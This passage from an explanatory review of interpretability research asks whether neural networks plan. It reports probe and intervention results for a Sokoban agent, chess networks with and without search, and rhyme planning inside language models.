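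| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often and their results varied widely, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in any way. The trained patterns still did much better, especially in the last layer. After the change, the probes often showed a new connected route, which suggests that the network had revised its plan rather than just being pushed into one wrong move.

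Bush and colleagues also saved 50 copies of the network during early training. The copies with more accurate internal routes gained more from extra thinking time. In this case, the third behavioural sign did indicate real planning.

### Information that the agent doesn't use

Bush and colleagues tested hand-made levels in which both routes led to success. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in difficult standard levels, where the gap between reading information and changing behaviour was much larger. The table gives the probes' accuracy as an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 100.

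| Probe | Accuracy | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The last column suggests that the agent relies mostly on the planned movements of the boxes, although the accuracy column alone might suggest that it relies on a detailed plan of its own walking route. Some failures were sensible, because the agent resisted pushing a box to where it would get stuck. When the researchers counted an intervention as successful if it could produce any alternative move that avoided an obvious dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes but only to 20.7% for the agent's direction.

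An intervention can also fail because it changes the wrong thing. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to particular parts of the network's memory, called path channels. Each one marks the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. Directly changing the agent's channels altered its action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for changes made using the probe. The probe had mixed these channels with others that merely tended to be active at the same time. The test also included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and its own route matters only when it isn't.

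The 2025 study also describes how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as possible parts of a route.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections that do this encode where each move leads, so they form part of a world model.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere.
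4. If two routes cross the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40-by-40-square level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

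This process fits the definition of planning used here, because the network forms possible routes, predicts where moves lead and rejects routes that fail before it acts. A year earlier, largely the same team had reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing several plans. They had looked for a stored value for each complete plan and found none. Failing to find a plan inside an agent is therefore weak evidence that it has none, because the agent may store the plan in a form researchers didn't expect.

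The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but its path channels don't represent length. The shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose a longer route. Because each step reduces the agent's reward, someone who saw only its behaviour would probably conclude, correctly, that it plans, but would also think that it compares the routes' lengths, which it doesn't.

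### Chess without explicit search

Chess programs usually combine a network with a search, and search matters more in chess than it did in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested two such programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with search on and off, and trained their own network to play without search.

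| Player | Search during play | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, full program | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, value network | No | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela, full program | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 95.4% | 2299 |

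Search added at least 440 rating points to each of the two programs. A player rated 440 points above an opponent should score about 93% in a match. Puzzle scores are a poor guide to search, however, when comparing different programs. Ruoss and colleagues' network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, and Leela's value network solved slightly more. Full games were a better guide, since AlphaZero's rating implies that it would score about 73% against Ruoss and colleagues' network.

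To train that network, the researchers had Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This took the equivalent of about 8,900 days of computing and produced 15 billion estimates. The network learned to predict these estimates, and during play it chooses the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

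This is a large-scale version of the maze agent with cached values, and Stockfish did the planning in advance. In its games, the network occasionally failed to win from clearly won positions. Several moves in such a position may have a predicted value close to 100%, and the network keeps no record of its earlier choices. It may therefore start on one way of winning and switch to another, whereas a player with a plan would normally continue with it.

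That behaviour is a useful clue, but it may come more from coarse values and a lack of memory than from a lack of lookahead. It was also hard to see in the final results because the researchers corrected for it. When the network's five best moves all seemed to win, they checked this with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice. The network therefore had a little help from a planner in reaching its rating of 2895, a grandmaster's level, against people on the website Lichess.

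"No explicit search" means only that no program outside the network performs a search. The network's layers could still carry out a short one, as Ginsberg's remark about gates implies. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 8 or 16 layers solved about 80% of a set of puzzles, while equally large networks with 2 or 4 layers solved 55% and 41%. This result is consistent with a chain of internal steps, but deeper networks could also be better at recognising complicated patterns.

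Impressive moves also aren't enough to tell planning from reactive solving. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) gives an example of what it calls long-term planning, in which its network found a famous king walk played by the grandmaster Nigel Short. But a network could find the same moves by judging each position well, one at a time.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

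Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves inside Leela's policy network, with the search turned off. Their study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), used puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without following it. It gives three kinds of evidence:

- They replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position. Changing the squares where later moves in the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move.
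- They found connections that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Blocking a single link of this kind made the right move much less likely.
- A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The probe alone doesn't show that the network uses the information. The other two experiments show that it does on these puzzles, because changing the information also changed the network's choice of move.

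Jenner and colleagues did not show that Leela's network runs a full search. They followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose positions where lookahead was especially likely, so the network may rely on simpler rules elsewhere. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences, but that this varies greatly with the position. If so, there is no single answer to whether the network plans, because it may look ahead in one position and react in another.

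Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the solution in its middle layers but its final layers choose a different move. The study attributes the mistake to learned preferences that override the lookahead. Someone who saw only the wrong answer might wrongly conclude that the network hadn't looked ahead.

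### Rhymes and improvisation in language models

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It might choose each one from what it has written so far, or it might choose a later word in advance and write towards it. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for the difference, because the last word of a line has to fit both the sense and the rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it a first line that ended with "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, they found internal activity representing "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible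 line ending in "green", although the couplet no longer rhymed.

The result is hard to explain if the model chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Changing the intended ending also changed the words before it, which shows that the model can choose an ending in advance and write towards it. Planning in the sense used here also requires working out what would follow from each candidate and comparing the results. It is less clear that the model did this, because it could have picked a rhyming word by association.

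Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt the researchers examined, while their own account of the Sokoban network is based on its fixed connections and applies to any level. But the language model is much larger, and nobody has a comparable account of a whole system of that size.

Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, writes rhymes differently. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues tested it on the same kind of poem and on short programming problems. They counted it as planning when it represented a later word in advance and that representation influenced the words leading up to it. The model improvised the poems. On the programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one word to the next. Further training to follow instructions refined its existing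 planning but did not create it.

Two models can both complete a couplet, one by choosing the last word in advance and writing towards it, the other by finding a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. The couplets alone would give a reader little evidence of which method each model used. Changing the task might help. If the examiner waits until just before the last word to ban the obvious rhyme, a model that has written towards that word should have more trouble finishing the line sensibly than one that improvises.

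These experiments concern what happens inside the network as it writes a short text. A model that improvises each word could still plan in its written reasoning, so researchers would have to alter that reasoning as well as the network's internal activity to find out how the whole system chooses.
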